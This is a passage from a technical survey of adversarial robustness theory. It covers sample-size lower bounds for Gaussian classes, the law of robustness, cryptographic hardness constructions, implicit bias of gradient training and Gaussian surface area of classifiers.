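Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), every algorithm needs at least on the order of r²√d/log d examples, even if it can use any kind of classifier and unlimited computing time.

The proof treats μ as random, with independent standard normal coordinates, and asks what a learner can know about it after n examples:

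1. The learner's best guess of μ is the average described above, shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). When n is much smaller than σ², a typical coordinate of this guess has size about √n/σ. The largest of the d coordinates is bigger by a factor of order √(log d).
2. If even the largest coordinate is at most r, the adversary may subtract the whole guess from every input with label 1 and add it to every input with label −1.
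3. After this change, both classes have the same distribution as far as anyone with the training examples can tell. Any classifier built from those examples is then wrong half of the time on average.

The condition in the second step holds as long as n is below about r²σ²/log d, where σ² is of order √d. The adversary needs the training examples but not the classifier, and uses a single perturbation for each class. The same attack therefore works against every classifier trained on that data, which may help explain why images altered to fool one network often fool others.

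The theorems describe growth with d and are largely uninformative at moderate dimensions. The upper bound shows that 64r²√d examples are enough when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and r is at most 1/4, which is 400 examples for d = 10,000 and r = 1/4. But a more precise theorem in the same appendix shows that one example is enough at that noise level. With the same d and r, the lower bound of r²σ²/(8 log d) examples is 0.02 for σ = 5, so it rules out nothing. With σ equal to half of d^(1/4) and r = 1/4, the lower bound exceeds one example only when d is above roughly 88 million. At d = 10,000, the evidence for a gap is the calculation in the table, which covers only learners that average their examples.

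Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage in image networks. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 learned to classify its training images correctly under attack, but on new images its accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. They then trained networks on parts of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. Accuracy without an attack stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

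Unlike the theorem for Gaussian classes, such experiments can't rule out that another method would succeed with the same data. But *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still reports that robustness learned by adversarial training often fails to carry over to new images.

### Filling the gap with unlabelled data

The learner needs more inputs to average away the noise, but they may not need labels. In the worked example, a classifier trained on one labelled input is right on more than 99.99% of ordinary inputs, so its predictions can serve as labels for new ones. The learner then multiplies each input by its predicted label and averages the results. One labelled and nine unlabelled inputs are about as useful as ten labelled ones. Adding the nine unlabelled inputs lowers the robust risk at r = 0.5 from over 99.9% to about 0.4%.

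Dan and colleagues credit three groups, led by Carmon, Stanforth and Zhai, with showing in 2019 that the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled. Wang and colleagues state a version of this result for the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, in which on the order of √d unlabelled examples are enough when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. The total amount of data still grows with d, but the number of labels can stay constant.

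This argument depends on having new, independent inputs. Wang and colleagues note that researchers studying adversarial training usually use no extra data, so that methods can be compared fairly. Instead, they create altered copies of the training images. In the Gaussian model, copies of one input would share most of its noise, so averaging them would not remove that noise the way averaging independent inputs does.

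### When the classes don't move apart

In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, the classes become easier to separate as d grows, because the distance from the origin to each centre, measured in units of σ, grows like d^(1/4). In the worked example, this distance is 20. This separation is why a single example can be enough for standard accuracy.

Dan and colleagues study learning when this distance is fixed. They measure the difficulty of a problem by the distance that remains between the two centres after the adversary has moved them as close together as possible, in units of the noise. Call this remaining distance S. The excess error, meaning how far a learned classifier's robust risk is above the best possible value, is then of order

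e^(−S²/8) · d/n,

up to factors that matter less than the exponential when S is large. Their method achieves this rate, and no method can do better on every problem with the same S.

Ordinary learning follows the same formula, with S as the distance between the original centres. Learning to resist the adversary therefore takes about as much data as learning to separate two clouds whose centres really are at the smaller distance.

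For σ = 1 and ℓ2 perturbations of size at most r, the two rates imply that robustness multiplies the number of examples needed for a given excess error by about e^(r‖μ‖₂ − r²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and r = 1, this factor is about 12 in any dimension, because the number of examples needed is proportional to d with or without an adversary. If r stays fixed while ‖μ‖₂ grows with d, the factor also grows. The factor stays below 3 if r is at most 1/‖μ‖₂.

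The method first estimates the mean and the noise from the data, then works out how an adversary would best move the estimated centres, and finally builds the most accurate classifier for the moved centres. Under an ℓ∞ limit with equal, independent noise in every coordinate, this amounts to shrinking each coordinate of the estimated mean toward zero by r and dropping those that reach zero.

Plain averaging lacks this correction. In one of Dan and colleagues' simulations, d = 50 and r = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, with μ equal to 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the other 49. As n grows, the average approaches μ, and its robust risk approaches 19.9%. The best classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust risk of 15.9%.

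### Inputs with gaps between them

Gaussian classes overlap, so inputs from different classes can be arbitrarily close. Schmidt and colleagues contrast Gaussian inputs with inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Any two different inputs of this second kind differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. Their two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + t.

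At d = 10,000, t = 0.124 is enough to learn this task from a single example with at most 1% standard error, even though each coordinate matches its pattern only about 62% of the time. But at an ℓ∞ radius of 3t, or 0.37, every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/6, even one built from the true patterns. At smaller radii r, learning a robust linear classifier requires on the order of r²d/log d examples. Since the relevant radii are of order d^(−1/4), this is again about √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

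Replacing every coordinate by its sign before applying the classifier solves the problem. An ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 then has no effect, because it can't make a 1 negative or a −1 positive. With this step, the linear classifier learned from one example has a robust risk of at most 1% for every r below 1. The two data models therefore require similar amounts of data for standard accuracy but very different amounts for robustness.

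MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a fixed layer of this kind to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. At r = 0.1, with no other change to the network, the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread across the whole range. Success against attacks on MNIST was therefore weak evidence that a defence would work on photographs.

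### Learning a new task from a prompt

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and developers usually have to repeat it for every task. In October 2026, Kumano studied whether a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models, can learn robustness once and then apply it to new pairs of Gaussian classes. The model receives labelled examples of a new task in its prompt and classifies a further input without changing its parameters. The adversary leaves the examples unaltered but may change the further input by an ℓ2 distance proportional to √d and less than ‖μ‖₂.

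The pretraining tasks share the same mean and noise, but each applies its own random rotation to the input space. After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, the model's robust risk on a new task with N examples in the prompt exceeds the best possible value by at most order 1/√T + 1/N. The constants in this bound may depend on d. The proof requires the model to have at least as many layers as there are different noise levels among the directions that carry signal.

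With only one noise level, ordinary pretraining works as well as adversarial pretraining, because the direction of μ is then optimal with or without an ℓ2 attack. With two or more noise levels, a model with ordinary pretraining does not reach the best robust risk, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

Pretraining doesn't remove the need for more data on each new task. For the same fixed excess error, Kumano finds that one example is enough for standard prediction, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples. The worked example with d = 10,000 and σ = 5 shows how this can happen under an ℓ2 limit. The class centres are 100 from the origin. After one training example, their distance from the origin along the learned direction is only about 20, so an ℓ2 attack with r = 50 defeats the classifier on nearly every input. After 20 examples, that distance is 67 and the robust risk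 is 0.04%. An attack with r = 1 would have little effect even after one example.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks whose classes did not appear in pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. These results suggest that some robustness transfers between image tasks too, though Kumano's theorems cover only Gaussian tasks that share a mean and noise.

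### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

To have low robust risk, a classifier must be correct on most inputs under every allowed perturbation. A chapter of Robey's dissertation covers probabilistic robustness, which requires the classifier to be correct under all but a small share of the perturbations around an input. This is a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

For Gaussian classes, letting the classifier fail on a small fraction of perturbations avoids most of the increase in error. If we pick a perturbation at random from the ℓ2 ball of radius r in high dimensions, its component along w is roughly normal with standard deviation r/√d. A classifier that may fail on 1% of perturbations then needs a margin of only about 2.33r/√d, compared with r in the worst case. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, σ = 1, r = 1 and d = 3,072, this requirement raises the error from 0.13% to 0.16%, while a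 worst-case attack raises it to 2.3%. The increase from random perturbations shrinks to zero as d grows.

Random ℓ∞ perturbations are almost as harmless. In the example with one strong and 3,071 weak coordinates, the most accurate classifier has a robust risk of 98% at r = 0.15. If we allow it to fail on up to 1% of random perturbations, its error is about 6 in a billion, so robustness hardly conflicts with standard accuracy. The extra data is also unnecessary by this measure. At d = 10,000, σ = 5 and r = 0.5, the classifier learned from one example has an error of about 0.008%.

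This is a reasonable standard of robustness to sensor noise or other accidental changes, but it offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can search for the remaining 1%.

### Attacks that keep the true label

In the two-cloud model, an attack can move an input deep into the other cloud, and the robust risk still counts the original label as correct. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) excludes attacks that change the true label. It uses a different model, with a single Gaussian cloud and a true label that depends on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. An attack is consistent if it doesn't change the input's distance from this hyperplane.

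A learned linear classifier can be vulnerable to consistent attacks only if its boundary is tilted relative to the true one. For standard Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 limit of r, the probability that a consistent attack changes the classifier's answer is

2Φ(r sin θ) − 1,

where θ is the angle between the learned and the true weights. An unrestricted attack changes the answer with probability 2Φ(r) − 1, so a consistent attack of size r does as much harm as an unrestricted one of size r sin θ. Some attacks change the distance from the true boundary without crossing it. They keep the true label but don't count as consistent, so the formula slightly understates the danger.

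If the labels contain no noise, the classifier's standard error is θ/π, so a standard error of 1% means sin θ = 0.031. At r = 1, a consistent attack then changes the classifier's answer on 2.5% of inputs, compared with 68% for an unrestricted attack. Most successful attacks of this size on an accurate linear classifier therefore succeed on inputs whose true label is also easy to change.

The protection weakens if r grows in proportion to the input's length. With r at 10% of the typical length, a consistent attack on the same classifier succeeds on 14% of inputs at d = 3,072 and on 78% at d = 150,528. In high dimensions, a slight tilt leaves many inputs open to attacks that don't change the true label.

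Vilucchio and colleagues also derive exact formulas for trained classifiers when n and d grow in proportion, and simulations at d = 500 agree closely with them. As n/d increases, the error under consistent attacks falls faster than the ordinary robust risk. This error generally stays above zero at finite n/d, because even the best estimate of the true weights leaves some tilt. However, if the learner has prior information that the weights take only a few possible values or are mostly zero, it can sometimes recover them exactly.

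The best estimator's standard error is proportional to d/n, so a learner needs a number of examples proportional to d to reach a given standard error. As d grows, the tilt has to shrink like 1/√d to keep consistent attacks equally rare when their size is a fixed percentage of the input's length. If the same rate still holds at larger sample sizes, this takes on the order of d√d examples, again √d times as many as accuracy alone requires.

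## Robust classifiers that exist but are large or hard to find

Even with enough data to identify a robust classifier, a learner may not find one. The model may have too few parameters, the search may take too long, or training may produce a fragile classifier that fits the data just as well.

### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that f(x) and f(x′) never differ by more than L times the ℓ2 distance between x and x′. If a classifier returns the sign of f(x), and f(x) = 1, an adversary must move x by at least 1/L to change the label.

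Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model can't have a small L if it fits noisy data too closely. Their theorem concerns n examples with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and no function can have a lower mean squared error on new data. Suppose that a model with p parameters gets its training error below the noise level by a fixed amount, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Then L is at least of order

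√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping L constant therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the data with no limit on L.

The inputs in this theorem have length about 1, so a function with constant L resists changes proportional to the input's length. For standard Gaussian inputs, whose length is about √d, the same bound becomes √(n/p), which does not depend on d. The extra factor of d in the parameter count is needed to resist perturbations whose size grows like √d.

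The proof uses isoperimetry in the form of a concentration bound: the score of a random input rarely differs from the average score by more than a few multiples of L/√d. The argument is simplest when the labels are random, 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model fits them perfectly. For d = 784 and L = 1, it runs as follows:

1. The average score of a fixed function f differs by at least 1 from one of the two labels. By the concentration bound, the probability that a random input gets exactly that label as its score is at most 2e^(−392), or about 10^(−170).
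2. About half of the examples have that label. With 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set, the probability that f fits them all is below 10^(−5,000,000).
3. A model can represent many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. If each of its p parameters takes one of 1,000 values, it can represent at most 10^(3p) functions. A lucky fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about 1.7 million.

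In general, the exponent in the second step is of order nd/L², and the logarithm of the number of functions is of order p, up to logarithmic factors. Setting the two equal gives the law.

About nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at every training input, whose height is that input's label. The model stores little more than the n inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. A smaller model can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. For MNIST's 60,000 examples, a model with 3 million parameters would keep 50 of the 784 dimensions, and L would rise to about √(784/50), or 4, up to a constant factor.

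### Parameter counts for real images

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an earlier experiment on adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million, far below 47 million. They suggest replacing the number of pixels with an effective dimension, which they estimate at 15 to 150 for MNIST. The law then predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. They call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiment measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images, while the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

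For ImageNet, which has 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of coordinates. Under that assumption, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 0.1 and 1 billion. They suggest that small network size may have been the only reason robust ImageNet models did not yet exist. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that figure, nd (the number of images times the effective dimension) is 560 million, a size that networks had already reached.

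The law also leaves out constants. In the calculation with random labels, including them reduced the required number of parameters from 47 million to 1.7 million. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with explicit but unoptimised constants. Even in the most favourable case, that version implies L > 1 on data of MNIST's size only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. The law is therefore evidence about how the required size grows with n and d, but a poor guide to how many parameters a particular network needs.

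### What the extra parameters pay for

In high dimensions, a function with a fixed Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on a single isoperimetric distribution. For d = 784 and L = 1, at least 96% of new inputs score within 0.1 of the average. The model made of bumps is an extreme case. It is smooth and returns the right label at every training input, but it is useless on new inputs because it gives nearly every one a score of about 0.

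The theorem is more interesting for a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, such as several separate clusters, because a smooth function can take a different value on each cluster. But telling the clusters apart may require few parameters. For example, a linear classifier with d weights can separate two Gaussian clouds whose centres are far apart. The model needs about nd parameters to memorise the label noise within the clusters while staying smooth.

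Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that their law depends on the noise, since without it a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly. They also point out that a learner could avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. A small network compressed from a large one is subject to the same bound if it still fits the noise.

A large L doesn't imply a high robust risk either, because L depends on the steepest place anywhere in the input space. If we make the bumps a thousand times narrower, L rises a thousandfold. New inputs are still far from every bump, so a small perturbation still has no effect on them. (The narrow bumps need as many parameters as the wide ones, so this example doesn't show that a small model can fit the noise and be robust.)

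L is an awkward measure for classifiers because, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness*, multiplying a score by a constant changes L but leaves every label the same. They instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier comes from a finite class, and its training error is lower, by a fixed amount, than the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves on new data. For inputs of length about 1, the average distance from an input to its boundary is then at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class and is at least n. Again, a distance that doesn't shrink with d requires p to be of order nd. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had boundaries further from the data.

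### Smoothness and robustness on new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, compare the worst squared error within an ℓ2 distance r of each input, averaged over the training data and over new data. If the ordinary training error is t, the worst-case training error is at most (√t + Lr)². On new data the worst-case error can't be below the noise level s. The gap between them is therefore at least

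s − (√t + Lr)².

With s = 0.25, a perfect fit, L = 1 and r = 0.3, the gap is at least 0.16. A smaller L makes the guaranteed gap larger, so a smooth model that has memorised noisy labels can look much more robust on its training data than it is on new data. Most of this gap has little to do with the adversary, since at r = 0 it is 0.25, the whole noise level.

From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on L for arbitrary data distributions, of order n^(1/d). The bound, which matches one in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), is extremely weak in high dimensions. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and doubling the number of images would barely change it.

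Most of the strength of the original law comes from isoperimetry. Peter reports that for arbitrary bounded data and models with moderately sized weights, the known bound is of order √(n/p), which requires only about n parameters for a constant L. Between isoperimetric and arbitrary data, the guarantee weakens as the data become more stretched. If a Gaussian's standard deviation in one direction is 20 times as large as in the others, the number of parameters the theorem requires falls by a factor of 400. Photographs are also stretched, so the full factor of d may not apply to them.

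A large model isn't necessarily robust, either. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One kind, whose first layer keeps its random starting values, remained fragile no matter how many parameters it had. The other became robust once its parameter count p reached about nd.

### Fitting clean labels robustly

Without label noise, a related question is how many parameters a ReLU network needs to correctly label every training input and all points within distance r of it. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many are enough for every possible set of n labelled inputs. Their answer depends on the ratio ρ, which is r divided by half the distance between the closest two inputs with different labels. This ratio must be below 1, because at ρ = 1 the balls of radius r around those two inputs touch.

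A network can fit n labels without any robustness using only about √n parameters (plus those connected to the input), because each parameter can store many labels in its digits. The law of robustness rules this out by limiting the size of the weights. Kim and colleagues show that robustness requires no extra parameters when ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), but for MNIST's n and d that is about one ten-millionth, which is too small to matter.

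For larger ρ, they prove that some datasets need a first layer with at least ρ²d neurons when n is larger than d. At d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, this means at least 196 neurons, which have about 154,000 input weights. The best construction they give for this range uses on the order of nd²ρ⁴ parameters, or about 2 billion at MNIST's size, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of parameters that the hardest datasets require lies somewhere between these bounds.

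### Enough examples, unlimited time

A model class large enough to contain a robust classifier might also be too large to learn from a practical number of examples. Learning theory measures the size of a class by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d dimensions, v is d + 1. Ordinary, non-robust learning needs on the order of v/ε examples to reach an excess error of ε when some classifier in the class makes no errors, and v/ε² otherwise.

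As Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found in 2019 that a learner that picks the classifier from the class with the fewest errors on perturbed training inputs does not always learn robustly, even when the VC dimension v is 1. In their example, no learner that has to return a classifier from the class can succeed. They also proved that a learner that may combine several classifiers can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed perturbations, though their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in v.

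In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri reduced this to the same order as ordinary learning, v/ε or v/ε². Their method finds the most robust classifier for every subset of the training examples, then takes a majority vote of these classifiers.

The vote works because a classifier trained on an example must be right on all its perturbations, assuming that the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Suppose we leave out one example at a time, and the vote of the classifiers trained on the rest fails on many of the omitted examples. Then many of the individual classifiers must be wrong on many examples at once, and their random training subsets must have missed all of those examples. A random subset misses 100 particular examples with probability 2^(−100). A class with a small VC dimension has so few patterns of errors that the total probability of such events stays small. The vote therefore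 fails on at most 60v of the omitted examples, however many examples there are.

This result is compatible with the √d gap that Schmidt and colleagues found for Gaussian classes. This result compares worst cases over all data distributions, for which even ordinary learning of halfspaces takes on the order of d examples. Ordinary learning is much easier for the Gaussian classes.

It also doesn't account for computing time. The method averages over 2^n subsets of the n training examples, and for each subset it searches the whole class for the most robust classifier.

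### A pattern hidden in near-Gaussian data

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) built a classification task in which computing time is the only obstacle to learning a robust classifier. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, and a robust one exists. A learner with unlimited time could find the robust one from on the order of d examples, but a large family of practical algorithms can't find it in reasonable time.

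In the task, the two classes differ only along a few hidden, randomly chosen directions. In every other direction, both classes have a standard Gaussian distribution. Along each hidden direction, the values in each class cluster around separate points, like the teeth of a comb. One class's clusters lie between the other's, so anyone who knows the direction can tell the classes apart.

A learner that doesn't know the hidden direction can detect almost no structure in the data. The points and their probabilities are chosen so that each class has the same mean, variance and higher moments as a standard normal variable, up to some order m. A random direction in d dimensions typically overlaps with the hidden one by only about 1/√d. When we project the data onto a random direction, the first difference from a Gaussian appears at order m + 1, and the small overlap shrinks that difference to about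 (1/√d)^(m+1). For d = 3,072 and m = 19, this is about 10^(−35).

The distance between neighbouring teeth is of order 1/√m, so the classifier would be fragile with only one hidden direction. With q hidden directions, an adversary has to change the pattern in most of them, which raises the required ℓ2 distance to about √(q/m). Bubeck and colleagues choose q much larger than m, so that the classifier withstands perturbations of any constant radius. The largest radius their proof allows is slightly below √(log d), while the inputs have length about √d.

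So far the task is hard even without an adversary. To make it easy in that case, the construction adds one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small positive number for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to label every input correctly. An adversary can erase the difference with a tiny change, leaving only the hidden pattern to distinguish the classes.

Bubeck and colleagues' hardness proof covers algorithms that access the data only through statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, such as one entry of a gradient, with a small error. Many standard methods work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. Each query can detect only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions. The authors prove that a robust learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially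 precise.

The proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour methods, because they aren't statistical-query algorithms. Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too, because distances to examples of the two classes have almost the same distribution. The construction also depends on inputs being close to Gaussian but not exactly Gaussian. Algorithms such as Lange and colleagues' need exactly Gaussian inputs to find robust classifiers efficiently.

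### Tasks built from cryptography

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the argument to all efficient algorithms, under an unproven but widely accepted assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In their task, one class is truly random strings and the other is the generator's outputs. An extra bit reveals the label, so learning is trivial unless an adversary changes that bit.

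A robust classifier exists because the outputs are rare. If the seed has half as many bits as the output, only 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings of length n are outputs. For large n, nearly all random strings differ from every output in more than about 11% of their bits. A classifier that looks for the nearest output could therefore tolerate changes to about 5% of the bits, although checking all the outputs would take far too long.

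The classifier can run quickly because the generator has a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Without the key, telling them apart is as hard as deciding whether a number is a square modulo the large number, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this construction. A classifier can use the key to recognize exact outputs, but the key doesn't show how to repair an output after an adversary has changed some bits. The classifier can try every combination of a few changed bits, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of changes. Whether the key allows a faster method is an open problem in number theory, so a fast classifier is known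 only for a fixed number of changed bits.

Degwekar and colleagues solved this problem with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a reader can correct a limited number of errors. They assumed only that there exist one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

| Task | Changes that a fast robust classifier tolerates | Basis for the claim that it is hard to learn |
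|---|---|---|
| Secret key for a pseudorandom generator | a fixed number of bits | recognising squares modulo a large number is hard |
| Error-correcting code with a secret key | an eighth of the bits | one-way functions exist |
| Noisy parity | about the square root of the number of bits | learning parity rules from noisy data is hard |

In the noisy-parity task, an algorithm can learn to generate new labelled examples of both classes and still be unable to classify perturbed ones. A good generative model of the data is therefore not always enough for robustness.

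Degwekar and colleagues also built tasks in which robust classifiers exist but none runs quickly. A better training method would not help with these tasks.

### Whether photographs are like this

All of these tasks combine a fragile clue that is easy to learn with a robust clue designed to be undiscoverable. Their inventors don't claim that photographs have this structure. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question for their explanation is whether hardness also holds for natural distributions, and add that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images would be.

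Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They prove a converse, that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn can be used to build one-way functions. If the task has some further natural properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly. Cryptographers have found few sources of public-key encryption, and it would be surprising if image classification were another. Degwekar and colleagues therefore suggest, optimistically, that efficient methods for learning robust image classifiers exist but haven't been found yet.

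The converse counts a task as "hard to learn" only if a single efficient adversary can reduce every efficient learner to guessing. Classifying photographs doesn't meet this definition, since the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues did far better than guessing under attack. Image classification could still be hard in a weaker sense, with some robustness easy to learn and the rest infeasible, but the converse doesn't apply to that case.

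### What gradient training finds

Ordinary training can also fail to find a robust network that is small and easy to describe. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clustered data. In the second paper, the inputs form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each cluster has one of two labels. Gradient training finds a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but an ℓ2 change of order √(d/k) can change its prediction, while a network with about one neuron per cluster can withstand changes of order √d.

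An example with 50 exactly perpendicular centres, half labelled 1 and half −1, shows where the factor of √k comes from. The fragile network has two neurons. The first adds up the input's projections on the 25 positive centres, the second does the same for the negative centres, and the score is the first neuron's output minus the second's. The weights are scaled so that the score at each centre equals its label. To attack an input at a positive centre, the adversary moves it slightly away from all 25 positive centres and towards all 25 negative ones. These 50 small effects add up, and the score reaches zero after a distance of √(d/50). For d = 3,072 that is 7.8, or 14% of the input's length.

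The robust network has 50 neurons, one for each centre. Each neuron stays at zero until the input's projection on its centre is more than halfway to the centre. Starting from one centre, an adversary has to move the input at least √d/2, or 27.7, to switch off that centre's neuron or switch on another. Spreading the change over many centres doesn't help, because small movements towards the other centres leave their neurons at zero.

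Both networks fit the data, but as the training loss approaches zero, gradient training moves the network towards a solution that separates the training inputs with weights that are small relative to the margin. In the example, the sum of the squared weights is about 280 times as large for the robust network as for the fragile one, when we scale each to keep its weights as small as possible. Averaging many centres into one neuron keeps the weights small but also makes the network fragile.

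The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers networks of any width, so a network can have more than enough parameters to be robust and still be fragile after training. The ratio between the two radii grows with the number of clusters and doesn't depend directly on d. However, the proof requires the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular. If they point in random directions, this limits the number of clusters to about √d, up to logarithmic factors. With that many clusters, the trained network fails at a distance of about d^(1/4).

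Later work found that modest changes to the network or the labels can reverse this preference. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal raised the ReLU's output to a higher power and proved that gradient training then finds a robust network on similar data. A rough calculation shows why the power matters. If we scale all vectors to length 1, a neuron that points at one centre responds to it with strength 1. A neuron that points at the average of 25 centres responds to each with strength 1/5, for a total of 5, so training favours averaging. Cubing the responses reduces that total to 0.2 but leaves the single-centre neuron's response at 1, so training favours the neuron that specialises in one centre.

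In *Feature Averaging*, also from 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the labels. They trained the network to predict each input's cluster, instead of only which of the two classes it belonged to. The network then learned the cluster centres separately, and merging its predictions into the two original classes gave a robust classifier.

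## Which classifiers stay robust in any dimension

The hard task built by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn requires inputs that are almost Gaussian. When inputs are exactly Gaussian, researchers can prove which kinds of classifier stay robust as d grows. They can also prove that such classifiers are easier to approximate from examples, although the approximation may not be robust itself.

### Boundary ratio and Gaussian surface area

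The boundary ratio of a classifier is the smallest number K such that the classifier's boundary volume is at most Kr at every ℓ2 radius r. If K = 2, at most 2% of inputs lie within 0.01 of an input with a different label, and at most 20% lie within 0.1.

Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008), in *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area*, used a related quantity to measure how hard a set is to learn. If A is the set of inputs that a classifier labels 1, the Gaussian surface area Γ of A is the probability that an input lies outside A but within r of it, divided by r, in the limit as r shrinks to zero. For a smooth boundary, Γ equals the Gaussian density integrated over the boundary, so parts where inputs are rare count for little. A hyperplane has infinite ordinary area, but its Gaussian surface area is at most 0.4.

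Γ includes only inputs on one side of the boundary, while the boundary volume includes inputs on both sides. For a smooth boundary and very small r, the boundary volume is therefore about 2Γr, and K is at least 2Γ.

K can be far larger than 2Γ because it also covers radii that aren't tiny. Suppose d = 2 and a classifier returns 1 only inside dots of radius one millionth, arranged on a square grid with a spacing of 0.01. The dots contain about 3 in 100 million inputs, and Γ is only 0.06. But every input is within 0.0071 of the centre of a dot, so the boundary volume at r = 0.01 is 1 and K is at least 100. Lange and colleagues similarly describe fragile classifiers as functions with many tiny islands that random inputs rarely hit but an adversary can reach.

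### One hyperplane or many

A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin has boundary volume 2Φ(r) − 1, the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −r and r. Because the normal density is at most about 0.4, this volume is at most about 0.8r, and it is close to 0.8r when r is small. The boundary ratio is therefore √(2/π), or about 0.8, in every dimension.

Moving the hyperplane away from the origin puts it where inputs are rarer, so no halfspace has a larger K. By the isoperimetric inequality, no classifier that splits the inputs evenly has a smaller one. (One table in the paper by Klivans and colleagues lists 0.8 as the surface area of a halfspace, but their definition gives half of that.)

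Now take a classifier that multiplies all d coordinates and returns the sign of the product. An adversary can change the label by pushing any one coordinate past zero, so the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the smallest coordinate. Each coordinate is within r of zero with probability 2Φ(r) − 1, and the coordinates are independent. The boundary volume is therefore

1 − (2 − 2Φ(r))^d.

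At r = 0.01, the product classifier has a boundary volume of 7.7% for d = 10, 55% for d = 100 and 99.97% for d = 1,000. The halfspace has a boundary volume of 0.8% in all three cases. Both classifiers split the inputs evenly, but the product's boundary consists of d hyperplanes instead of one, and its K is 0.8d.

Kane proves in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomial Threshold Functions* that a classifier returning the sign of a degree-k polynomial has Gaussian surface area at most k/√(2π), or about 0.4k. The sign of the product of all d coordinates, which is a polynomial of degree d, reaches this limit exactly.

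### Boundary ratios of common classes

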